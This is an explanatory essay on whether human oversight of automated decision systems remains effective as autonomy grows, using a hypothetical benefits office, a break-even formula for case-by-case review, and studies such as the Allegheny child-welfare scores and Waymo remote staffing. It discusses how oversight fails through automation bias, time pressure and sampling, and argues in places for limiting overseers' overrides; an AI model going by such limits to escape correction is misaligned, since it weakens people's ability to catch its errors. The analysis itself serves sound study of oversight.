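# Whether human oversight of automated decision systems can remain effective as those systems grow more autonomous

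## What overseeing an automated decision system involves

Human oversight of automated decision-making means making people responsible for monitoring software that makes decisions about others, and for correcting its errors. Public agencies use such software to assess benefit claims, banks to approve loans, employers to screen job applicants, and hospitals to suggest diagnoses. These organisations commonly promise that a person oversees the software, and the law requires this for some of the riskier uses. But the software does more and more between human checks, and it is not obvious that the person overseeing it can still do much good.

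### The system and its autonomy

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a case, or that produces the score or recommendation on which the decision rests. The definition includes scores and recommendations because an official who approves whatever the software suggests exercises little judgment. Canada's federal government uses a similar definition. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, that includes software that only shows an officer a score or a summary before the officer decides. The software need not use artificial intelligence; it can follow a list of fixed rules. The guide does exempt software that only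 applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. That exemption is a little too broad for oversight, because a programmer can get a simple rule wrong too, and the software then repeats the mistake on every file.

Suppose a hypothetical benefits office uses a system that decides 10,000 claims a week and gets 2% of them wrong. In 200 cases a week, someone goes without money they are legally entitled to or receives money they are not. The staff don't know which 200 cases are wrong, because wrong decisions arrive in the same format as right ones, with the same letter attached.

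The administrator in this office is the official who makes decisions with the system's help, or in whose name the office issues them. The overseer's job is to check and correct the system. She overrides it when she replaces its decision with a different one. In a small office, one person may do both jobs.

A system's autonomy is how much it does between the points at which a person can intervene. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as separate from its capability, since developers can choose different levels of autonomy for the same model. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step.) A crude program that does sums in the background all day, unwatched, has far more autonomy than a very capable system that has to ask before every action.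 The benefits office could therefore raise its system's autonomy without changing the model, by dropping the rule that a clerk must sign each decision.

What a system can do is another separate matter. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for information and media technology, uses the term "action-space" for the range of actions an agent's tools and permissions allow. An office worried about leaving a system unsupervised can shrink this range, for instance by letting the software read claimants' records but not issue payments.

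For officials, the corresponding word is discretion, the authority to depart from the standard outcome when the facts of a case call for it. A claims officer who accepts a late form because the claimant was in hospital is using discretion. Software that accepts late forms whenever someone has ticked a box marked "hospital" does not use discretion, because its programmer made that judgement earlier for a whole class of cases. A superior or a statute grants discretion, and the official may have to justify how she used it, whereas autonomy describes only how far the software runs before anyone can stop it.

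### In, on and over the loop

Human-factors researchers have long used scales to grade how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely. Three human roles are enough for most purposes, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives their usual names. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person over the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance.

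In the benefits office, a clerk in the loop opens each of the 10,000 claims and approves the result before any letter goes out. A clerk on the loop watches the claims, and the system pays or refuses each one unless she stops it. A manager over the loop sets the rules and the tolerable error rate, then reads the monthly figures without seeing individual claims. The two clerks, but not the manager, are doing continual supervision, in which a person approves each decision or watches the system while it runs.

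The people in each of these positions can oversee the system more or less thoroughly. At a research seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that monitoring may cover every output or only a sample, and that some checks happen only when an affected person asks for one (reported in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). A clerk who is nominally on the loop but reads only one claim in a hundred has a role much closer to the manager's.

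AI agents shift people's role from approving actions towards reviewing them. An agent may take hundreds of small actions in one task, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each one "impossible by construction". IMDA concludes, less strongly, that continuous oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It advises organisations to require human approval at chosen checkpoints, such as before an agent deletes data or makes a payment. A person is still in the loop, but only for actions that someone identified in advance.

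### Someone who answers for the result

Oversight also has to provide a person or body that answers for what the system does. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences.

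The consequences need not be formal. An ombudsman usually cannot punish an agency, but it can expose bad administration, and parliament can then act on what it finds. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information. For a related reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. If the benefits office published its system's source code, anyone could read it, but nobody would have to, and the office would not have to reply to those who did.

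Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation, and it is hard to see how software could fill that role. A system can print reasons for refusing a claim, but a tribunal cannot reprimand it, fine it or end its career. The clerk, the manager, the office or the company that supplied the software has to answer for the 200 wrong decisions. An accountability gap exists when a decision does harm and nobody can fairly or effectively be called to account for it. One way to create such a gap is to give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn about in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

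### Why the supervision seems never to end

With these terms in place, the argument for permanent supervision goes as follows.

1. People write a system's rules or train its model in advance, and cases will turn up that they did not foresee.
2. The system cannot recognise all of its own errors, and it cannot answer for any of them.
3. Somebody else therefore has to find the errors, correct them and answer for them.
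4. Either a person does this by supervising the system continually, or a second layer does it, meaning people or software that check the first decision-maker or overseer.
5. The second layer makes errors of its own, so it needs supervising too.

The claim about unforeseen cases is the easiest to defend. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Some of its recommendations were unsafe, and the errors were especially worrying for rare cancers and unusual patients, which its training had not covered adequately.

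Premise 2 needs the word "all", because systems can catch some of their own errors. A benefits system could detect that a claimant's income records contradict the income on the form and pass the case to a person. But it will do so only if somebody built that mechanism, and the EDPS cautions that even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a more principled method, conformal prediction. The system proposes a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the right one is among them. It goes ahead if the set holds a single answer and leaves the choice to a person if there are several. This helps, but with a guarantee of 98% the right answer can still be missing from one set in fifty, and the system cannot identify those sets.

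The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that an office must choose between continual supervision and a second layer, because it has other options. It can keep difficult claims away from the system, limit what the system may do, or accept errors that cost little and are easy to reverse. It can also rely on claimants to report errors, though they have much more reason to complain about a wrongful refusal than an overpayment, and someone still has to hear the complaints. The argument is strongest for decisions that matter a great deal and are hard to undo, and for errors that the people affected are unlikely to notice or report.

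The infinite regress of checkers that Premise 5 seems to start is less worrying if people in each layer check different things. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which developers track performance over many cases and retrain the system when it drifts. Compliance staff form a further layer and enforce regulations and contracts. People in the later layers can often work from summaries, so those layers may need fewer people. Johann Laux's proposal for two degrees of oversight is similar.

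In its official advice, IMDA already tells organisations to audit human overseers regularly by tracking how often they reject or change what an agent does and how long they take to review it. Very few overrides, or very quick approvals, may mean that people are approving everything without checking it. But a careful reviewer of a good system will also rarely override it, so somebody has to interpret the numbers, which repeats the regress on a smaller scale.

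### Wiener's warning

Much of this argument predates the systems it now concerns. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and so always stays open to correction. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any such machine, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

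Wiener argued that, besides reacting slowly, people may have a working switch and not know when to use it. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

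The owner of that factory finds out too late, even though nothing there moves too fast to see. This makes the bottles a closer parallel to the benefits office than any runaway machine is. The benefits system can issue a refusal in a second, but the evidence that the refusal was wrong may arrive months later with an appeal, or never.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) calls this difficulty the "paradox of autonomy and supervisability" and suggests that designers may have to reduce the speed or scope of a system's decisions until people can keep up. That would work, but the office would lose some of the speed it bought the system for. Wiener advised that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This is good advice for a manager over the loop, but an office can state its purpose with great care and still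 leave out a claimant nobody foresaw.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that she can change what the system does, or at least the consequences. A factory robot may need a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that admissions staff can disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or interventions that the workplace ignores by default. In the benefits office, she must be able to overturn a refusal and have the payment go out. Organisations weaken this power when they name an administrator as the decision-maker but discourage or forbid departures from the system's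 answer.

They use "epistemic access" to mean that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are open to her and what each would lead to. She does not need perfect knowledge. This condition is harder to meet when she cannot inspect how the system works, when she gradually loses skill because she no longer decides cases herself, or when she is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other information shows that it is wrong.

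Self-control here is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, including the ability to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Such oversight fails even when the supervisor isn't lazy. The volume and speed of decisions test self-control most, but time pressure also weakens the other conditions for oversight. An overseer with a few seconds per case learns little about it, and one with only a split second to override a decision may have no power to do so.

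An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist in charge of an admissions system might overturn its decisions when it ranks people of colour highly. Role conflicts are probably a more common problem. A personnel manager whose task is to invite only the best candidates may also have to correct unfair rankings, which can mean inviting people whose applications look weaker. The way an organisation supervises and rewards its overseers also affects their intentions, and a second layer of oversight can strengthen or weaken them. An overseer who expects to explain her decisions may take more care. If she has to file a report whenever she overrides the system but not when she agrees with it, she may become more inclined to agree.

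Sterz and colleagues add that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A clerk who could not have changed a decision is therefore not morally responsible for it, even if her name is on the letter. Her superiors may still discipline her, which would be accountability in Bovens's terms because it involves an actor, a forum and consequences. But disciplining her would be unfair, so the accountability gap would remain.

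The definition deliberately relies on words like "sufficient" and "fitting", because overseers in a factory and an admissions office need different amounts of power and knowledge, and because effectiveness comes in degrees. The benefits office therefore cannot tell from the definition alone whether its overseer is effective enough. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which the office would have to measure. It would need to know how many of the 200 wrong decisions the overseer corrects, and how many of the 9,800 right ones she wrongly overturns.

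## Reviewing decisions one at a time

In case-by-case review, a clerk forms her own view of each claim before she accepts or overrides the system's decision. She can overturn correct refusals as well as incorrect ones, so whether her review makes decisions more accurate depends on how well she can tell them apart. Reviewing every claim this way may therefore not be the safest arrangement, even if it feels that way to the office.

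### When review reduces errors

Call the system's error rate e. Let h be the share of its wrong decisions that the overseer overturns, and f the share of its right decisions that she overturns. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every claim has only two possible answers, so that overturning a wrong decision always makes it right. After her review, the remaining errors are the wrong decisions she missed, which make up e(1−h) of all claims, and the right decisions she spoiled, which make up (1−e)f. The final error rate is therefore

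e(1−h) + (1−e)f

Review helps only if this comes to less than e. Subtracting e from both sides and rearranging gives

h/f > (1−e)/e

The left side measures the overseer's discernment, or how many times more likely she is to overturn a wrong decision than a correct one. The right side is the number of correct decisions the system makes for every wrong one.

Suppose a reviewer overturns 60% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones. She is 30 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, which sounds like very good oversight. The table applies these rates to 10,000 claims from systems of different quality.

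| System's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Wrong after review | Ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 160 | 960 | 4 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 | 19 |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 196 | 276 | 49 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | 199 | 219 | 199 |

In every row, the reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and spoils 2% of the right ones. With the worst system, she cuts the error rate from 20% to 9.6%, but with the system that errs 2% of the time, she raises it to 2.76%. She corrects 120 of that system's wrong decisions but spoils 196 of its 9,800 right ones. She would break even with a system whose error rate was about 3.2%.

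Put simply, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. With the 20% system, 88% of her overrides are correct, compared with only 38% with the 2% system. An office could estimate this share by having a senior colleague recheck a sample of overrides. That is much less work than rechecking every claim, but it would not show how many errors she had missed.

The bar probably rises faster than the table shows, because h is unlikely to stay at 60% as the system improves. Developers tend to fix the obvious errors first, and the errors that remain may well look plausible to a clerk too.

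A sensible overseer could respond by overriding only when she is very sure. Say she now overturns 20% of the wrong decisions and 0.1% of the right ones, a ratio of 200. The 2% system then ends the week with about 170 wrong decisions instead of 200. She missed 160 of these and introduced about 10 herself. She has changed only about 50 claims in 10,000, so her override rate would look much like that of someone who approves everything.

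An overseer can improve on a system that is more accurate than she is, but only if she can pick out the disagreements in which she is likely to be right. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of the psychological evidence, uses the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, a doctor's mistakes are independent of the tool's, and she overrides it whenever she disagrees. Then h is 80% and f is 20%, a ratio of 4 where she needs 9. The error rate doubles from 10% to her own rate of 20%, so the tool adds nothing.

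### When one kind of error is worse

So far every error has counted the same. In a benefits office, a wrongful refusal may leave a family without rent money, while a wrongful payment may cost the office a modest sum. Suppose the office judges a wrongful refusal to be ten times as bad. When the overseer reviews refusals, each error she corrects is a wrongful refusal and each error she adds is a wrongful payment, so the condition becomes

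h/f > (1−e)/e × (cost of a wrongful payment ÷ cost of a wrongful refusal)

If 2% of refusals are wrong, the ratio she needs falls from 49 to 4.9, which she easily exceeds. For approvals, the two harms are reversed and the ratio rises to 490. The office should therefore ask her to review refusals but not approvals, even though her skill and the system's accuracy are the same for both. If the office promised that a person reviews every decision, she would have to review approvals too, and those reviews would do harm.

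The factor of ten is a value judgement, and people will disagree about it. An official responsible for preventing fraud might choose a factor below one. An office that doesn't choose a factor is in effect using a factor of one, which few claimants would accept. The calculation should also include the reviewer's salary and the delays that review causes.

### What oversight policies assume

Legislators have mostly assumed that human overseers can tell good decisions from bad ones. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance and ten documents about controversial risk-scoring tools in the United States. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement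 to be "meaningful". Green's first criticism is that there is very little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require, and that most of the evidence suggests they cannot.

The restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to get around, because an agency can comply by having a clerk approve everything. Some of these laws also let people request human review of an automated decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom will not know they can ask.

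Policies that protect discretion at least give the overseer real power, but the studies Green collects suggest that officials often use it badly. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk-assessment software's recommendations to release defendants before trial, and in several places they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In the terms used above, the London officers had a low h, and the judges seem to have had a high f.

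The evidence about judges is harder to interpret than the evidence about police. A court can find out whether a released defendant reoffended, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so some of those overrides may have been right. Judges may also have weighed something the score leaves out. Neither point explains why defendants of different races fared differently when their scores were equal.

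Green finds that none of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight, though they suggest that it includes the authority to disagree, an understanding of how the system works, and attention to all the relevant information. Officials in high-stakes settings usually have the authority already. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

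Green's second criticism is that promising human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The break-even formula supports Green here by showing that a large benefit from review can be a sign that the agency should not have bought the software. When a system is wrong 96% of the time, a reviewer needs very little discernment to improve on it. The overseer who catches 60% of errors would cut that rate to about 38%. Her department could truthfully report that human review had prevented most of the mistakes, but the system would still be unfit for making arrests.

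Green concludes that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm it doesn't trust without frequent overrides, and that it should have to justify both the algorithm and the oversight publicly before adopting them. The first requirement is too strict if the goal is accuracy. Suppose clerks working alone get 15% of claims wrong and a system working alone gets 20% wrong. The system and the overseer described above would together get 9.6% wrong, which would serve claimants better than the clerks or the system alone. But Green is right that someone should have to show the overseer performs that well before the office relies on that oversight.

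### Which advice people follow

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. An overseer makes an omission error when she fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and a commission error when she follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore useful advice, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Both tendencies make review less effective, since automation bias lowers h and algorithm aversion raises f.

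Walter (2023), a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, reports an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. A system's wrong answer can also lead overseers to misjudge cases they would otherwise have got right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The break-even formula does not show this loss, because it compares the reviewed decisions with the system's, not with those the doctor would have made alone. One remedy is to have overseers record a provisional decision before seeing the system's. Green counts this among the more promising designs, and it should help most where overseers are competent to decide the case themselves.

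*Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, summarises their experiment testing whether people correct the errors that matter most. From short personal profiles, 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles. 66% of participants preferred the model's advice when they had to accept it unchanged. That share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the advice, and they reported more confidence in their predictions.

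The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. More worryingly, they were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did adjust a badly wrong estimate, they tended to change it by less. Human review is not much use as a safeguard if it mainly catches small errors. However, the students had no special expertise in the task, and a short profile may have given them little basis for correcting a large error. A claims officer with a full file might do better.

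Much of the recent research suggests that people follow an algorithm's advice when it fits what they already believe, rather than following or rejecting all of it. This pattern is called selective adherence. In one pair of experiments, researchers gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others believed it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants leaned towards the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether they believed it came from the algorithm or the expert.

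In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen report a similar finding among Dutch police officers who used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their intuitive professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust. This tendency may help officers with sound instincts catch faulty recommendations, but it may also lead those with prejudiced instincts to reject fair ones.

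Selective adherence is especially bad for error correction when the system and the overseer share a prejudice. A system trained on biased records will make many of its mistakes against the same people a biased overseer expects to do badly. Her value of h is then lowest for the claimants who most need her to catch errors, and the office's overall figures may not show this.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), tested this worry directly. The researchers, mainly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could return or keep money that somebody had lent them. They used the results to train models to recommend people for jobs and loans. Each model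 had a "generic" version that used gender and nationality and a "fair" version that excluded both. Excluding them made the models somewhat less accurate, with accuracy in the lending task falling from 91.7% to 84.5%.

Gaudeul and colleagues then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone, with the fair AI or with the generic AI, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Those with an AI knew which kind it was, but they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women instead. The generic AI also made them more likely to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

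These professionals hardly deferred to the software. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation. The discriminatory AI still changed the outcome, because it had a small effect in the same direction over many decisions.

In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants' preferences affected their choices, but no more strongly with an AI than without one. This is a weaker finding than the paper's conclusion that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they never found out whether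 their decisions had been right, which would make it hard to improve. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the Commission, concludes that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

When an AI is better than the people using it, human involvement tends to make its decisions less accurate, although working together may produce slightly better decisions than the people would make alone. In-Mind reports this, drawing on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone and a 2025 article by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey about why highly reliable decision-support systems often lead to poor performance. The break-even formula predicts this pattern for any accurate system whose overseers have only ordinary discernment. It also predicts that average results will hide large differences between tasks, so an office cannot tell from a meta-analysis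 whether its own overseer helps.

### The child-welfare workers who resisted faulty scores

The best evidence for case-by-case review comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that gives its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The score reflects how likely the children are to be removed from their home or reported again. Staff then decide whether to send the case for investigation. For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros for information the county held, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high.

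In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 calls in which the workers had a real choice. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% if it was not. The displayed score made almost no difference for calls that deserved the highest risk level, which workers were about as likely to send for investigation even when the display was more than 12 points too low.

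The workers paid attention to the tool. After the county introduced it, they investigated 71% of calls at the highest risk level, up from 58%, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed near 45%. They also had good reason for decisions that matched the corrected scores. Among the families visited with scores from 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

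The workers did less well with scores that were too high. The county required a supervisor's approval to drop a call that the tool flagged as having the highest risk of a child's removal. Workers still dropped 34% of all flagged calls and 43% of those flagged by mistake. They were right to drop the mistaken flags more often, but the difference is modest, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers discounted inflated scores below the top range. The workers seem to have been better at noticing a child in danger whom the tool had missed than at sparing a family it had wrongly flagged. That may be sensible, since missing an abused child is usually the worse error, but an unnecessary investigation also harms a family.

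De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers' decisions with a corrected prediction, which can itself be wrong, and they could not vary the conditions as in a laboratory experiment. They suggest several reasons for the good result. The workers could still open the county's records, where the information was correct even though the tool had misread it. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. And because the tool displayed a score without its inputs, the workers had no convenient summary that might have discouraged them from looking at the records.

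The first reason probably matters most, and it limits how far the result extends. The workers had information that the tool lacked, because they had heard the call and could see the true records. The ETH students had only a short profile to compare with an estimate. A glitch that turns real data into zeros is about the easiest kind of error for a well-informed overseer to correct. When the tool has all the right data and still makes a poor prediction, the worker may have no extra information with which to correct it.

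Frontline staff often have information that could reveal an error, if the process lets them use it. Polish job centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into profiles. According to GISWatch, a report series on technology and human rights, staff conducted a computer-based interview, the system gave each piece of data a score from 0 to 8, and the resulting profile determined what help a person could apply for. Staff had met the jobseeker and might have noticed when a profile made no sense. But AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that jobseekers had no right to learn how the system worked, challenge its decision or demand human intervention. Correcting an error therefore depended on staff noticing it without help from the jobseeker, who knew most about the case.

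### Deferring to the system in advance

If overseers make many good systems worse, perhaps they should stop intervening. In the talk *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow an AI's advice least when it would help them most. Himmelreich argues that an overseer who recognises this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he reached the Sirens, and that if she does not, other people may make the commitment for her.

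Deferring sets both h and f to zero and leaves the error rate at e. It therefore beats review exactly when the overseer falls short of the break-even ratio, adjusted for the harm done by each kind of error. In the table, a commitment to defer would prevent 76 wrong decisions a week with the 2% system but add 1,040 with the 20% system. Himmelreich's argument is sound for an office using the first system but not the second, so it cannot support a general policy, and Himmelreich limits the conclusion to some situations.

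It is defensible for other people to impose the commitment on the overseer, even if it sounds high-handed. A bad override harms the claimant, and the overseer has no right to make the claimant worse off just because she trusts her own instincts. If her manager has good evidence that her overrides do this, taking away her power to override is ordinary management. Somebody else must then answer for the decisions, since she no longer can.

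A more serious difficulty is that Odysseus knew what he would face, whereas an office that stops its overseer from overriding the system relies on a past error rate, and the system or its data can change after that rate is measured. If the Allegheny workers had committed to following the score, they would have followed faulty scores until somebody else found the fault. Unforeseen cases raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

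One way to keep some of the benefit is to defer to AI but have people reconsider at checkpoints, as *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) recommends, so that they can step in when evidence emerges that the AI is mistaken or working outside its domain. The benefits office could let the overseer overturn a refusal only when she can point to information the system did not have, such as a letter from a hospital. This rule would have allowed many of the Allegheny overrides and stopped a recruiter from rejecting a fair recommendation on a hunch. But it would also stop an experienced officer from acting on a justified suspicion that she cannot yet put into words, so in a high-stakes case she should be able to pause the decision while she looks for evidence.

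A growing number of human-factors researchers have somewhat reluctantly come to a different view, that except in special circumstances, nobody should use a tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a human expert. They worry about systems that are reliable enough to make people complacent but still make mistakes that someone needs to catch. Complacency hardly matters once a system is so reliable, as an automatic transmission is, that there is little left to catch.

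This standard is too demanding if only average accuracy matters. If experts get 10% of cases wrong and a system gets 5% wrong, an overseer who approves everything the system decides still halves the error rate. Approving everything reduces errors on average as long as the system is even slightly more accurate than people. A wide margin makes more sense as a precaution, because the office may have measured the error rate badly, the system may do much worse on unusual claimants than on typical ones, and its rare mistakes may be worse than an expert's. How wide the margin should be depends on how much the office knows about these risks.

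A very low error rate doesn't make complacency harmless at scale either. A system that gets one claim in a thousand wrong still makes ten errors in every 10,000 claims. Case-by-case review is a poor way to find them, because an overseer would need to be at least 999 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one to avoid introducing more errors than they fix. That is a reason to look for errors in other ways, such as by making it easy to appeal.

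All of these proposals depend on knowing h, f and e for the particular office. Walter would allow people to act as monitors only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases that are known to be wrong. An office could use the same idea to test an overseer, by slipping claims with known answers into her queue and counting her overrides, but it would need many such claims. If she overturned 10 out of 500 right decisions, her true f could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. Even if the office knew that she caught exactly 60% of errors, her ratio could be anywhere from 17 to 60. The 2% system requires a ratio of 49, so after 500 test claims the office still could not tell whether her review was helping.

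## Volume, speed and the limits of attention

The break-even calculation did not count the reviewer's time. If a clerk in the benefits office needs six minutes to read a claim and form her own view, 10,000 claims a week take 1,000 hours to review. After meetings, leave and training, she has perhaps 30 hours a week for reviewing, so the office needs about 33 clerks.

### What the hours buy

The cautious overseer described earlier, who overrode the system only when she was very sure, cut the week's wrong decisions from 200 to about 170. Thirty-three clerks working as she does would together prevent about 30 errors a week, or roughly one each. Employing them may be worth the money if each error is a wrongful refusal that leaves a family unable to pay the rent. But an office that bought the software to save staff time is unlikely to spend so much of that time checking it.

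If the office hires five reviewers instead, they have 150 hours a week between them, or 54 seconds a claim. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read 225 words in that time, which is enough to compare the form with the system's summary but not to go through three months of bank statements. The Allegheny hotline staff caught faulty scores because they had heard the call and could open the county's records. A reviewer with 54 seconds is also allowed to open the file but doesn't have time to do so, though the office can still truthfully report that a person reviewed every claim.

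The office would do better to spend the 150 hours on fewer claims. If 3,000 of the 10,000 claims are refused and the office reviews only those, each gets three minutes. That is still half the time a proper review takes, but the calculation in the previous section already gave a reason to focus on refusals.

The number of claims may rise above 10,000. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, warn that AI agents acting for members of the public could greatly increase demand for public services, because applying would take little effort. If claims doubled, the office could buy more computing power for its system within days, but its five reviewers would have 27 seconds per claim until the office hired more.

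### How many machines one person can supervise

A person supervising robots or AI agents has a different problem from a clerk with a pile of finished decisions. Each machine works alone for a while and then needs her attention, and she wants to know how many she can keep going at once. Researchers in human-robot interaction call this number fan-out. If U is the time a machine runs unattended and I is the time each intervention takes, then

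fan-out = U/I + 1

If a machine can run unattended for U minutes and each intervention takes I minutes, its full cycle lasts U + I minutes. In that time, an operator can complete (U + I)/I = U/I + 1 interventions, one for each machine. If machines run unattended for 20 minutes and interventions take two, she can supervise 11 machines.

Now suppose the machines do more complicated work in their 20 minutes, and she needs eight minutes to understand what each one has done. The fan-out falls to 3.5, so she can manage three machines with a little time to spare. If the machines ran for 80 minutes and she still needed only eight, she could supervise 11 again. But a longer run usually leaves her more to understand. Greater autonomy lets one person supervise more machines only if the time needed to check each run grows more slowly than the run itself.

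Even then, 11 is an upper limit, because it assumes that no two machines ever need her at once. If their requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of a little over four minutes for a two-minute intervention. That wait is acceptable for a benefit claim but not for a car that has stopped in the middle of a junction.

Careless supervision also raises fan-out. A supervisor who glances at each machine for six seconds and approves whatever it has done reaches a fan-out of 201. To know whether she is actually supervising the machines, her employer also needs to measure which errors she catches.

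Driverless taxis already operate with few human staff per car. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is 43 cars per person, or at most 1.4 minutes of staff time per car per hour if the whole fleet were on the road. Waymo's cars gave over 400,000 rides a week, so the staff had less than two minutes for each ride. Nobody can watch 43 cars at once, so the arrangement works only if the cars rarely need help and can detect when they do.

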